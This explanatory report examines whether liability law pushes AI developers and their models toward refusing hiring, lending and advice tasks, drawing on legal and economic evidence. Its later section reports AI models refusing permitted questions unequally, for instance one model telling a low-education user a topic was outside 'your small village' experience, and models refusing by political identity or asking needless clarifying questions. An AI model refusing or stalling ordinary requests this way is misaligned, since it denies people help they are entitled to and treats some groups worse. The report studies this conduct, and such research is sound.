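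OpenAI has rewritten the rule, which since November 20, 2026 has covered "building or offering AI tools" that give other people licensed advice and has prohibited any claim that the AI itself holds professional credentials. On its face, the new wording applies to a company that sells a legal chatbot and no longer to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease. The contract has become more permissive for ordinary users while states are suing the company.

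### Rules against practicing without a license

Practicing law without a license carries an older and in some ways stricter kind of liability. Every American state reserves legal practice for licensed lawyers, though the states define it differently and often vaguely. An unlicensed person who gives excellent legal advice may still break the law, so testing a chatbot for accuracy would not protect its operator.

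Bloomberg Government describes how publishers and software companies have dealt with these rules. In 1967, a court convicted a non-lawyer of a misdemeanor over a best-selling book on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on appeal on First Amendment grounds. In 2014, South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled for LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents for a fee, finding that helping customers complete forms with their own information was not legal advice. LegalZoom also states in the first line of its terms that it is not a law firm.

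LegalZoom's product is an example of defensive design. The company kept operating but sold forms without advising customers which one they needed, much as a hiring vendor might provide summaries instead of a ranking. In January 2023 DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help, went further and canceled a plan for its AI to coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. The threat of punishment for unlicensed practice can therefore lead to refusal, though this case involved a courtroom stunt rather than an ordinary question to a chatbot.

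New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have put chatbots under the same kind of pressure. According to StateScoop, the original bill prohibited operators from letting a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would violate licensing laws if a person gave it. It covered lawyers, doctors and several other professions. An early Assembly version also banned "any medical or psychological advice" (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025).

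Users could have sued for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was willful. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* adds that an operator could not have avoided liability by warning users that the chatbot was not human. The bill exempted developers that only license their technology to others. OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT, but a hospital would have been liable for a chatbot it built on an OpenAI model.

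That text would have given companies good reason to make their chatbots refuse, because neither careful testing nor a disclaimer was a defense and many users pay little or nothing per answer. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have had to guess where lawful information ended and unlicensed practice began. A state bar committee endorsed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but warned of "potential chilling of legitimate uses of AI", partly because the bill extended to architecture and interior design. The committee asked legislators to begin with the professions where bad advice is most dangerous.

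The committee also gave the main reply, which is that chatbots now produce detailed advice like that of professionals, and this can mislead and harm people. It thought operators should pay for the damage when a chatbot does something that would be a crime if a person did it. On this view, the law is meant to cause some refusals. A receptionist at a law office must also decline to tell a caller whether to plead guilty. The reply is more convincing when a chatbot gives bad advice to somebody who could have asked a lawyer than when it gives good advice to somebody who could not afford a lawyer.

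The legislature narrowed the bill before anyone could see its effect. The May 26, 2026, version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit an operator from knowingly letting a chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be illegal for a person. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its terms of service or safeguards.

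These amendments remove most of the incentive to refuse. A chatbot could explain eviction law in detail as long as it did not pose as an attorney, and its operator would have a reason to build safeguards against posing as one. It remains somewhat unclear when confident, specific advice becomes impersonation. The amended bill went no further. It returned to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and lawmakers adjourned that week, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports. In October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different chatbot law, about companion chatbots and children.

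Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed narrower laws on AI and mental health in 2025. After Illinois banned AI therapy, the therapy app Ash stopped accepting users there, though the same app remained available in most other states. Because Illinois banned the activity outright, Ash's withdrawal does not show what a company would do under a law that lets it defend a carefully designed product.

### How far the comparison carries to hiring and lending

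A malpractice claim concerns one patient, and the doctor can often see the danger in advance. If a patient has chest pain and a family history of heart disease, an extra test produces evidence about that patient that may later protect the doctor in court. A disparate impact appears only in selection rates, so a model can't detect it when ranking one applicant. The surgeons who gave up trauma surgery are a better comparison, because they made one decision about a whole line of work, as a vendor would if it switched off ranking.

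The closest equivalent of the defensive scan might then be a bias audit. Both add cost and create a record for court, and the doctor and the lender carry on working afterward. Lenders that search for a fairer model mainly to satisfy an examiner, as some interviewed by Black and colleagues did, are practicing a kind of assurance behavior. If companies respond to liability as doctors do, it should lead to too many audits before it leads to many refusals.

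Evidence from medicine may understate how much liability makes AI models refuse, because doctors take a legal risk by doing nothing. American hospitals with emergency departments must examine anyone who arrives and stabilize those in danger, and patients can sue doctors who abandon them during treatment or miss a diagnosis. Doing more is therefore often the safest course for a doctor. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, has no duty to rank a manager's applicants, and an applicant whom the chatbot declined to assess would struggle to sue the developer. Lenders are in between because they need not use a model but must decide on each complete application.

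Payment, however, gives many American doctors a reason to be defensive that AI developers lack. These doctors and their hospitals earn more when they order more tests, and the patient's insurer covers most of the bill, so a defensive test can be profitable. A developer earns nothing extra from a page of warnings and may lose customers to a rival whose model answers directly. Part of the 5% may reflect the way doctors are paid, in which case a chatbot under the same legal pressure would hedge less than a doctor.

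Insurance further complicates the comparison because malpractice insurers pay most of the damages, and a doctor's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on that doctor's own record. In an average year between 1991 and 2005, about 7% of the doctors covered by one large insurer faced a claim, and fewer than 2% had a claim that led to a payment. Doctors still changed their behavior, perhaps because a lawsuit takes years and can damage a reputation even when the doctor wins. A developer that pays its own judgments has a stronger financial reason to be careful than most doctors, though an employer whose insurance covers discrimination claims may have a weaker one.

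The size of the effect in medicine is no guide to its size in AI models. A 5% change in hospital spending is the sum of small decisions by thousands of doctors, only some of whom fear liability. A developer that retrains its model changes the answers for every customer at once, so the same legal pressure could lead to no refusals or to a complete withdrawal from hiring.

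## How employers and lenders responded to discrimination law before AI

Employers and lenders judged applicants under discrimination law for decades before language models existed, so their record is a closer guide to this question than medicine's. Some studies find that employers hired fewer people from the groups a law protects, but economists dispute most of these findings. There is little evidence that employers hired by quota. Upstart and Earnest, two lenders whose models came under scrutiny, changed the models and kept lending.

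Only some of this evidence concerns liability for discriminatory outcomes. The best-known studies of disability and age discrimination law mostly measure the effects of other pressures, such as the cost of adapting a workplace or the risk of a lawsuit over a firing.

### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which took effect in July 1992, forbids employers to discriminate against disabled workers and requires them to make reasonable accommodations, such as buying special equipment or allowing part-time work. *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (Acemoglu and Angrist, 2001) compared disabled and nondisabled people in a large government survey from 1988 to 1997. After the law took effect, the number of weeks a year that disabled men and women under 40 worked fell by about 10–15% relative to nondisabled people, while their relative wages did not change. The drop seemed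 larger in medium-sized firms, perhaps because the law exempted the smallest ones, and in states where workers filed more discrimination charges.

Employers hired fewer disabled people but did not clearly become less likely to let go of those they already employed. This is evidence against the theory that fear of lawsuits over firing was the main cause. Acemoglu and Angrist also roughly estimated that, for each disabled worker, the law cost an employer $1.50 to $12 a week in lawsuits and about $23 a week in accommodation.

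In *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, Jolls and Prescott (2004) separated the effect of the ADA's accommodation duty from that of its ban on discrimination. Before 1992, some states already had laws like the ADA, most banned discrimination without requiring accommodation, and three had no such law for private employers. In the first years of the ADA, disabled employment fell by about 10% in states where the accommodation duty was new, compared with states that already had one. Jolls and Prescott found little or no effect where the ban on discrimination was new, but that result is less secure because it is based on only Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi.

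Other economists doubt that the ADA reduced employment at all. Houtenville and Burkhauser (2004), in *Did the Employment of People with Disabilities Decline in the 1990s*, repeated the analysis for people who reported a work-limiting condition in two surveys a year apart. These people have longer-lasting disabilities, and the law is more likely to protect them. For this group, the ADA's negative effect largely disappeared. Their relative employment began to fall in the mid-1980s, soon after Congress made disability benefits easier to get, and it rose briefly in 1992. *Assessing Post-ADA Employment* also found little evidence of an effect on weeks worked in a restricted sample. However, Acemoglu and Angrist had run a check similar to Houtenville and Burkhauser's on one pair of years, and their results for older men and younger women barely changed.

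If the ADA did reduce employment, the most likely reason is its requirement that employers accommodate disabled workers. Disparate-impact law imposes no comparable cost on companies whose models rank applicants, so the evidence from disability law gives little support to the claim that liability makes models refuse.

### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

The 1991 Act is a more direct test because it put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers. Opponents called it a quota bill, predicting that it would push employers to hire by quota. Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer tested that prediction and summarized their results in the magazine *Regulation* (2003).

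Employers do not seem to have responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1991 by hiring by quota. Quotas should have made the black share of employment grow fastest in the industries with the fewest black workers. This had been happening before the Act, but the trend then reversed. In the middle third of industries, the black share rose from 6.67% in the mid-1980s to 7.29% in 1988–1991, then fell to 6.98% in 1993–1996. Black men's working hours fell by about 2% relative to white men's. *Q-Word As Red Herring*, a law review article, also argues that disparate-impact liability does not lead to hiring quotas.

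These results are evidence against the Office of Legal Counsel's view that the threat of suit pushes employers to hire by race. They do not rule it out, because individual employers could have done so without it showing in industry averages.

Employers did change how they dismissed people. Before the Act, about 1% of black men's jobs ended in a firing in any four-month period, roughly twice the rate for white men. Afterward the two rates were about the same. But black men lost their jobs as often as before, because employers apparently waited and included them in the next round of layoffs. A worker can challenge an individual firing much more easily than a layoff of a hundred people.

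Oyer and Schaefer do not think disparate impact was the main cause. The Act also let victims of intentional discrimination seek damages of up to $300,000 from the largest employers, and it removed the limit in cases of racially motivated firing. Discrimination suits in federal court more than doubled between 1991 and 1995. All these changes came just after a recession and reached the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected states to use for comparison. The disparate-impact provisions were also a small change, since they mostly undid a two-year-old Supreme Court ruling.

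### Age-discrimination law

Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor, explains why a law against discrimination might discourage hiring. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they didn't get a job, but a fired employee can point to good performance reviews. An employer worried about lawsuits may therefore avoid hiring people who could later sue over being fired.

Lahey (2006), in *State Age Protection Laws and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act*, tested whether age-discrimination law reduced employment among white men over 50, the group most likely to sue under the federal age law. Workers had 300 days to file a federal complaint in states with their own age-discrimination laws, but only 180 days elsewhere. After federal enforcement grew stronger in 1979, older white men in the 300-day states worked 1–1.5 fewer weeks a year than those in other states (0.8–1.3 fewer in the version published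 in 2008). They were also 0.2 percentage points less likely to be hired. Lahey found no such effect for women or minorities.

The economist David Neumark draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Stronger federal enforcement added the most protection in states that had no age law of their own, and older workers did relatively better in those states, which would suggest that the law helped them.

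For *Do State Laws Protecting Older Workers from Discrimination Reduce Age Discrimination*, Neumark, Burn and colleagues (2019) sent fictitious résumés for retail sales jobs in all 50 states, some from applicants aged 64–66 and others from applicants about 30, and counted the invitations to interview. Stronger laws did not reduce callbacks for older applicants. In states that allowed larger damages for age discrimination, employers seemed to discriminate less. That result depends on how the researchers weighted the states, and states with strong laws may differ in other ways. The experiment also covered only one kind of job. *Did Stronger State Age Discrimination Laws Reduce the Adverse Impacts of COVID-19* (Bui, 2023) found very little evidence that stronger laws protected older workers during the pandemic recession, and some evidence that they made matters worse.

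Even if Lahey is right, avoiding older workers differs from a model's refusal because the employer still judges the applicants and rejects them. A model that copied this behavior would rank older applicants lower. A software vendor also lacks the employer's motive, because it does not employ the applicants it ranks and so cannot be sued for firing them.

### Whether *Griggs* replaced tests with degrees

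Many people argue that *Griggs* led employers to stop testing applicants' general ability and demand college degrees instead. If they are right, employers responded to outcome-based liability by giving up a useful tool, which is close to how AI models would respond under the refusal argument.

O'Keefe and Vedder (2008), in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, give the fullest version of this argument. They cite a 1963 survey in which 84% of employers used some kind of personnel test. In their account, the *Griggs* ruling made a general intelligence test expensive and risky to defend. A degree also suggests ability and persistence, and few people challenged employers for requiring one. O'Keefe and Vedder say their paper does not "prove" the effect, and they call for more research.

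The argument has a legal problem because the ruling restricts degree requirements in the same way as tests, as Slate Star Codex's *Don't Blame Griggs* (2017) points out. Defenders can reply that courts and enforcers treat degrees more leniently in practice. But Slate Star Codex adds that other countries seem to rely on degrees too, without a ruling like *Griggs*. Econlib (2013) relays a blogger's argument that the law has little effect on employers' preference for degrees. None of these writers compares similar employers with and without the legal risk, so the size of any effect is unknown.

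Employers also kept testing applicants. As many as a third of large employers adopted systematic skills tests during the 1980s, and O'Keefe and Vedder cite a later report that 65% of companies used some form of screening before hiring. Employers increasingly used personality tests or narrow tests, such as whether an applicant could work with a particular spreadsheet program. One testing company offered more than 600 assessments, most of them on computing or other technical skills.

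An employer that replaces an intelligence test with a spreadsheet test has done roughly what the Supreme Court asked. But O'Keefe and Vedder believe general ability matters more than any one skill in jobs that change over time. If so, the switch may make hiring for those jobs worse. An equivalent AI model would score applicants on listed skills but decline to identify the best candidate overall.

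Legal risk can also encourage employers to use tests. Kenneth Willner, a lawyer who represents employers, told the EEOC in 2007 that companies look for objective measures partly because managers' unstructured judgments can lead to discrimination claims.

### A test that did not reduce minority hiring

Employers might drop a job test because they assume it will reduce minority hiring. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, checked that assumption at a retail chain with 1,363 stores. Between June 1999 and June 2000, the stores replaced paper applications with computer kiosks that gave each applicant a 100-question personality test. Store managers saw the result as a red, yellow or green rating, and the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone rated red. Stores got the kiosks at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that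 had them with stores that did not yet.

Minority applicants scored worse on the test, but the racial makeup of the people hired did not change. The new hires stayed 10–12% longer, or about ten days given the chain's median job length of 99 days, and the gains were similar for minority and white workers.

These results are consistent if managers' interviews already reflected the same average difference between groups as the test. Suppose managers using interviews hired 10% of white applicants and 8% of black applicants. If the test showed the same average difference but distinguished better between individuals, managers would still hire about 10% and 8%, but they would choose different people. A test reduces minority hiring only if it rates minority applicants lower than the judgment it replaces.

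The same comparison applies to an AI model. Removing a model with a low ratio, such as 0.72, makes the disparity worse if the recruiters who would otherwise do the work produce a ratio of 0.65. The study is a limited guide, though, because it covers one company and a personality test, not the kind of aptitude test at issue in *Griggs*, and it measures productivity by length of service.

### What managers do when they lose information

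Many states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. These laws restrict information but do not make anyone liable for unequal results. They are relevant here because a manager also has to decide with less information after a model refuses.

A manager who can't see applicants' criminal records may use race to guess who has one. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A and 10% in group B have a record, and the manager won't interview anyone with more than a 20% chance of having one. If the manager can see the records, 70% of group A and 90% of group B can still get an interview. If the manager can't see them and judges applicants by their group, nobody in group A can. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it is illegal when the guess is based on race.

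For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws there barred job applications from asking about criminal records. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants originally received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After those employers removed the question, white applicants received 43% more. Agan and Starr think that employers were relying on an overestimate of how many black applicants had convictions.

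In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen used the different dates on which places adopted ban-the-box laws to estimate the laws' effect on employment. They found that the laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

Later work weakens this second result. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis with the original government survey and a much larger one. The original survey gave a similar result, but the larger one showed no clear effect. Evan Rose found that Seattle's law made little difference to the jobs or earnings of people who did have records. Agan and Starr's experiment is still good evidence about callbacks from the employers they contacted, but fewer callbacks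 may not mean fewer jobs if applicants find work elsewhere.

Whether a model's refusal would have this effect depends on what it withholds. A manager who still has 300 full résumés needs more time to review them but has the same facts. A manager without time to read them may fall back on names, schools or neighborhoods, which makes the refusal more like a ban-the-box law.

### Two lenders under scrutiny

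Upstart, an online lender, decided on personal loans using a model that considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. In 2017 it obtained the first no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in which the agency's staff stated that they did not intend to take action against Upstart over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In return, Upstart agreed to test the model and report the results.

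The CFPB published some of those results in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, and the CFPB did not replicate them.

An improvement of this kind can leave the legal measure unchanged. If a traditional model approved 40% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, the ratio of the black approval rate to the white rate would be 0.75. If a new model raised both rates by 27%, to 50.8% and 38.1%, the ratio would still be 0.75, even though more people in both groups got loans. A lender that feared disparate-impact claims could still use the gain in accuracy to argue business necessity.

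In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically black institution, a more expensive loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the Center's methods, but it stopped grouping colleges by students' average entrance-test scores and adjusted its model so that colleges serving mainly minority students were not at a disadvantage as a group. It also agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, review its lending.

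Relman Colfax found that Upstart approved black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants and looked for less discriminatory models. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a smaller disparity. The lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed disagreed on the same question.

Upstart gave up its no-action letter in 2022 because it wanted to change its model without waiting for the CFPB to review each change. It had made loans for about three years before receiving the letter and continued after giving it up. The letter's legal protection may have helped Upstart attract partner banks, but the company was evidently willing to lend without it.

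Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Until 2023, the company also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using the college default rates, keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair results and report to the state.

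In both cases, scrutiny led the company to redesign its model. But these are only two companies, and both depended on automated lending. A bank that considered a similar model and abandoned it on its lawyers' advice would have left no public record.

### How often plaintiffs win

A rule that plaintiffs can rarely enforce should have less effect on companies. Michael Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) found that plaintiffs won roughly a fifth to a quarter of their disparate-impact claims in federal employment decisions. Stacy Seicshnaydre's *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?* (2013) found that plaintiffs succeeded in about a fifth of 92 appeals under the Fair Housing Act.

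Hiring cases are also uncommon. In the ADA's first five years, 9.4% of the charges that workers filed under it with the EEOC were about hiring, and 62.9% were about the loss of a job. Lawyers may not want a hiring case if the lost wages are small.

The win rate does not measure a company's whole risk, because strong cases often settle before a court decides them. Earnest paid $2.5 million without losing in court. Defense costs matter as well. If s is the yearly chance of a suit, w the chance of losing it, J the judgment and D the cost of the defense, a company's expected yearly cost is

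s(wJ + D).

Suppose s is 1%, w is 20%, J is $10 million and D is $1 million. The expected cost is $30,000, and $10,000 of that would remain even if the company were certain to win. If the company's lawyers wrongly put w at 60%, they would estimate the cost at $70,000 and might recommend much more caution than the risk justifies.

Companies seem to react to the fear of liability as well as to actual liability. Lahey argues that publicity about a law could change employers' behavior without any rise in lawsuits. Acemoglu and Angrist found that the ADA's apparent effects peaked in 1994 or 1995, and they suggest that high-profile cases may have worried employers until courts settled what the law required. If that is right, companies may be most cautious about AI now, while *Mobley v. Workday* is undecided, and become less cautious as courts explain what the law requires.

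But employers do not always fear a discrimination law. Lahey (2008) found that state age-discrimination laws had little effect on older workers before federal enforcement grew stronger in 1979, and suggests that employers either knew little about those laws or did not consider them a threat.

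## What refusal costs and who bears it

How much a refusal harms applicants depends on the decision that replaces the model's answer. In a large hiring experiment, more applicants got jobs when an AI interviewed them and a person made the decision. During the pandemic, small banks that automated their paperwork lent more to Black-owned firms. But a refusal can also prevent harm, because many employers using the same model may repeat its mistakes, and people who review a biased model's recommendations often follow them.

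### What happens after a refusal

When a model declines to judge an applicant, a person may decide instead, someone may use a worse tool, or nobody may assess the applicant at all. In the running example, 113 of the 136 applicants that model A chose would do the job well. The table below covers the case where the model refuses and the employer still interviews 136 people. The figures for the recruiters and the keyword filter are invented, and the last row assumes that half of all the applicants are capable.

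| Who or what picks the 136 | Capable people interviewed | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 113 | – |
| A recruiter who reads every résumé carefully | 118 | +5 |
| A recruiter who skims | 100 | −13 |
| A keyword filter | 90 | −23 |
| Nobody (the first 136 to apply) | 68 on average | −45 |

The careful recruiter makes better choices than the model but needs 25 hours to make them.

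Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the number of jobs or loans is fixed. An employer with one vacancy will still hire somebody, so a refusal mostly moves the job from one applicant to another, though the employer loses time and may make a weaker hire. A lender usually has no fixed number of loans. If its model refuses to assess a borrower and nobody else does, that borrower loses the loan and no other applicant gains one. The developer bears little of the loss in either case.

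### Interviews and assessments by AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them passed an initial check. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The rest could choose between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters. A recruiter then reviewed every interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

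| Share of applicants who… | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still in the job after a month. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, only 15% expected the AI to produce more offers. The AI covered more of the required topics, and applicants it interviewed reported sex discrimination about half as often (3.30%, compared with 5.98%). Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of the paper that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

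The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

This experiment suggests that an employer can lose something when a model refuses even to collect information for a human decision. It is weaker evidence about models that rank or reject people, because recruiters made every decision. The firm also judged each applicant against a standard instead of filling a single post, so making one person an offer did not have to mean rejecting another.

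*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment on technology jobs in which professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews, about 1,000 in all. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' career success a year later, measured by whether they had found jobs and how senior those jobs were. Shortlists based on the AI's scores also had a higher share of women, by over 10 percentage points, and of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, by over 7 points.

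The same experiment found that automated interviews discourage many people from applying. Requiring applicants to record answers on a website, with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview. A live online interview cut it by 17 points. Recorded interviews deterred many of the most qualified applicants, and women more than men. An employer that loses half its applicants this way may end up with worse hires even if it scores the remaining ones more accurately.

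People did better than models in a simulated hiring task that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. The models were more likely than people to form new biases about groups, even from neutral data, according to Recruiting News Network. Tech Brew reports that newer models sorted ethnic groups into different jobs even more than older ones did, because they drew stronger conclusions from a few past outcomes. For example, after two members of a group failed in a sales job, a model might stop recommending that group for sales. An employer whose model learned from past hires in this way might benefit if the model refused.

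### Automated lending

In March 2020, the U.S. government created the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses loans to get through the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans and the government guaranteed them in full, so lenders did not have to worry about default. Lenders received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of loans from fintech lenders, the online companies with the most automated systems, compared with 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% from small banks. This was partly because automated lenders could make smaller loans profitably and serve areas with few bank branches.

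To isolate the effect of automation, Howell and colleagues followed small banks that automated their processing during the program. Before automating, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned businesses. That share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other business characteristics. The increase was larger in places with more racial animus, which suggests that discrimination by bank staff was part of the problem.

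The online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 applications almost at random to banks and fintech lenders. Fintech lenders showed no racial gap in approvals, but banks were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to otherwise similar firms. Among applications that went to banks, Black-owned firms were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from the program. Evidently, many of the firms that a bank did not serve never found another lender. This is some of the best evidence on how a refusal can harm a borrower.

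However, the software in this study checked payrolls and processed documents, and did not predict who would repay. The results therefore show how unequal the human alternative can be, but do not show that a model that judges creditworthiness would be fairer.

Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022, using U.S. mortgage data, that more accurate prediction can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. In group A, 80% of applicants have a 4% chance of default and 20% have a 14% chance. Group B is the same size, but the split is 60% and 40%. An old model that cannot tell these applicants apart gives everyone the average risk of 7%, so the lender approves them all. A better model identifies the riskier applicants, so the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's falls from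 1.00 to 0.75.

If the better model refused to answer and the lender went back to the old one, group B would gain more approvals than group A. The lender's default rate would rise from 4% to 7%, and more borrowers would take on loans they could not repay. The refusal would help some borrowers and hurt others, but a disparate-impact measure would record only the smaller gap in approval rates.

### Answering only when confident

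A developer can try to limit refusals to the cases in which a model is most likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. The model gives each prediction a confidence score, c, and answers only if

c ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. Raising τ reduces the share of cases that the model answers, known as its coverage, and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate.

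Model A classifies 240 of the 300 applicants correctly, or 80%. Suppose it is confident about 200 of them and right about 176 of those, or 88%. It is then right about only 64 of the other 100. Passing those 100 to a recruiter reduces the employer's mistakes if the recruiter judges more than 64 of them correctly. If the recruiter gets 75 right, the total correct rises from 240 to 251. If the recruiter gets 55 right, the total falls to 231, and the employer has also paid for the recruiter's time.

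The improvement may be much larger for some groups than for others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text. In one test, the model judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. It had learned to rely on negation words such as "not", so it did badly on groups of pairs where that shortcut failed.

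| Share of pairs the model answered | Accuracy, worst group | Accuracy, next-worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| 50% | 75% | 95% | 20 points |

Accuracy rose for both groups, but the gap between them grew because the shortcut made the model confident in some of its wrong answers. In a test on photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model answered fewer cases.

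A hiring model that favored unbroken employment might underrate capable women with career gaps, and do so with high confidence. If only low-confidence cases went to a recruiter, no one would review those mistakes.

Jones and colleagues found that selective prediction improved accuracy for every group when the models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups. This partial remedy requires data on each person's group, which many lenders avoid using. The experiments used small models built for a single task, so the size of the effect may differ in a modern language model.

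### Whose questions models refuse

Refusals can also burden some chatbot users more than others. When a job seeker or borrower asks for advice directly, the information the model has about that person may affect whether it helps.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each one. Claude Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model, refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

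In one refusal, Claude told the user that the question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It often gave other users correct answers to the questions it had refused. Discrimination law probably didn't cause these refusals, since science questions carry little legal risk. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training from human ratings may have taught the model to avoid answering when it might mislead someone.

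In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests from invented users. The model refused conservative political requests from 76% of liberal users and 44% of conservative ones. It also refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups, when they asked for information that OpenAI restricted. The researchers chose requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so refusals would be much rarer in ordinary use.

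Recent models seem less sensitive to a user's education or English. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) added a line to a model's stored memory, such as one saying the user had left school at 15, and measured how often answers left out information that mattered to the user's decision. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for Gemini with users who spoke English as a second language, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Stored preferences had more effect than identity did. This test counted missing information rather than outright refusals, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 test.

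Refusal rates still differ by race, but not always in the same direction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that, on political topics, Claude Haiku 5.5 most often refused users whose biographies suggested they were white, at 22.0%. *VISTA* (2026) tested six older models that describe images. Qwen2-VL refused questions about 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, while four of the other models refused at most 2.2% for any group. The second test is closer to hiring because it varied the person being judged instead of the person asking.

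Counts of outright refusals can miss unequal treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also counted needless requests for clarification, which leave the user without help too, and found them concentrated among users who stated their identity. According to *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), some bias tests discard refusals before scoring a model's answers, so a model could seem fair to a group it often declines to help. An audit that covered only answered applications would likewise miss a disparity created by refusals.

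None of these tests involved approving loans or ranking applicants. They show that unequal refusals can happen, but not how often a borrower or job applicant would face one.

### One model's mistakes at many employers

A refusal can help applicants if it stops many employers from making the same mistake about them. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games. They found that among people who applied to ten positions that used pymetrics, its models rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. The vendor stored an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so a second employer might not evaluate that person separately, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Some employers used the same model, which made a second rejection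 automatic.

Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to get their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

One objection is that some people may be poorly qualified for every job they apply for, in which case independent recruiters would reject them too. The researchers compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, whose rejections looked independent. But that experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, so it could not show how often employers agree that a real applicant is weak. The simulation answers the objection better because every simulated applicant would have received a recommendation from at least a tenth of the vendor's models,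 so nobody was unsuitable for every job.

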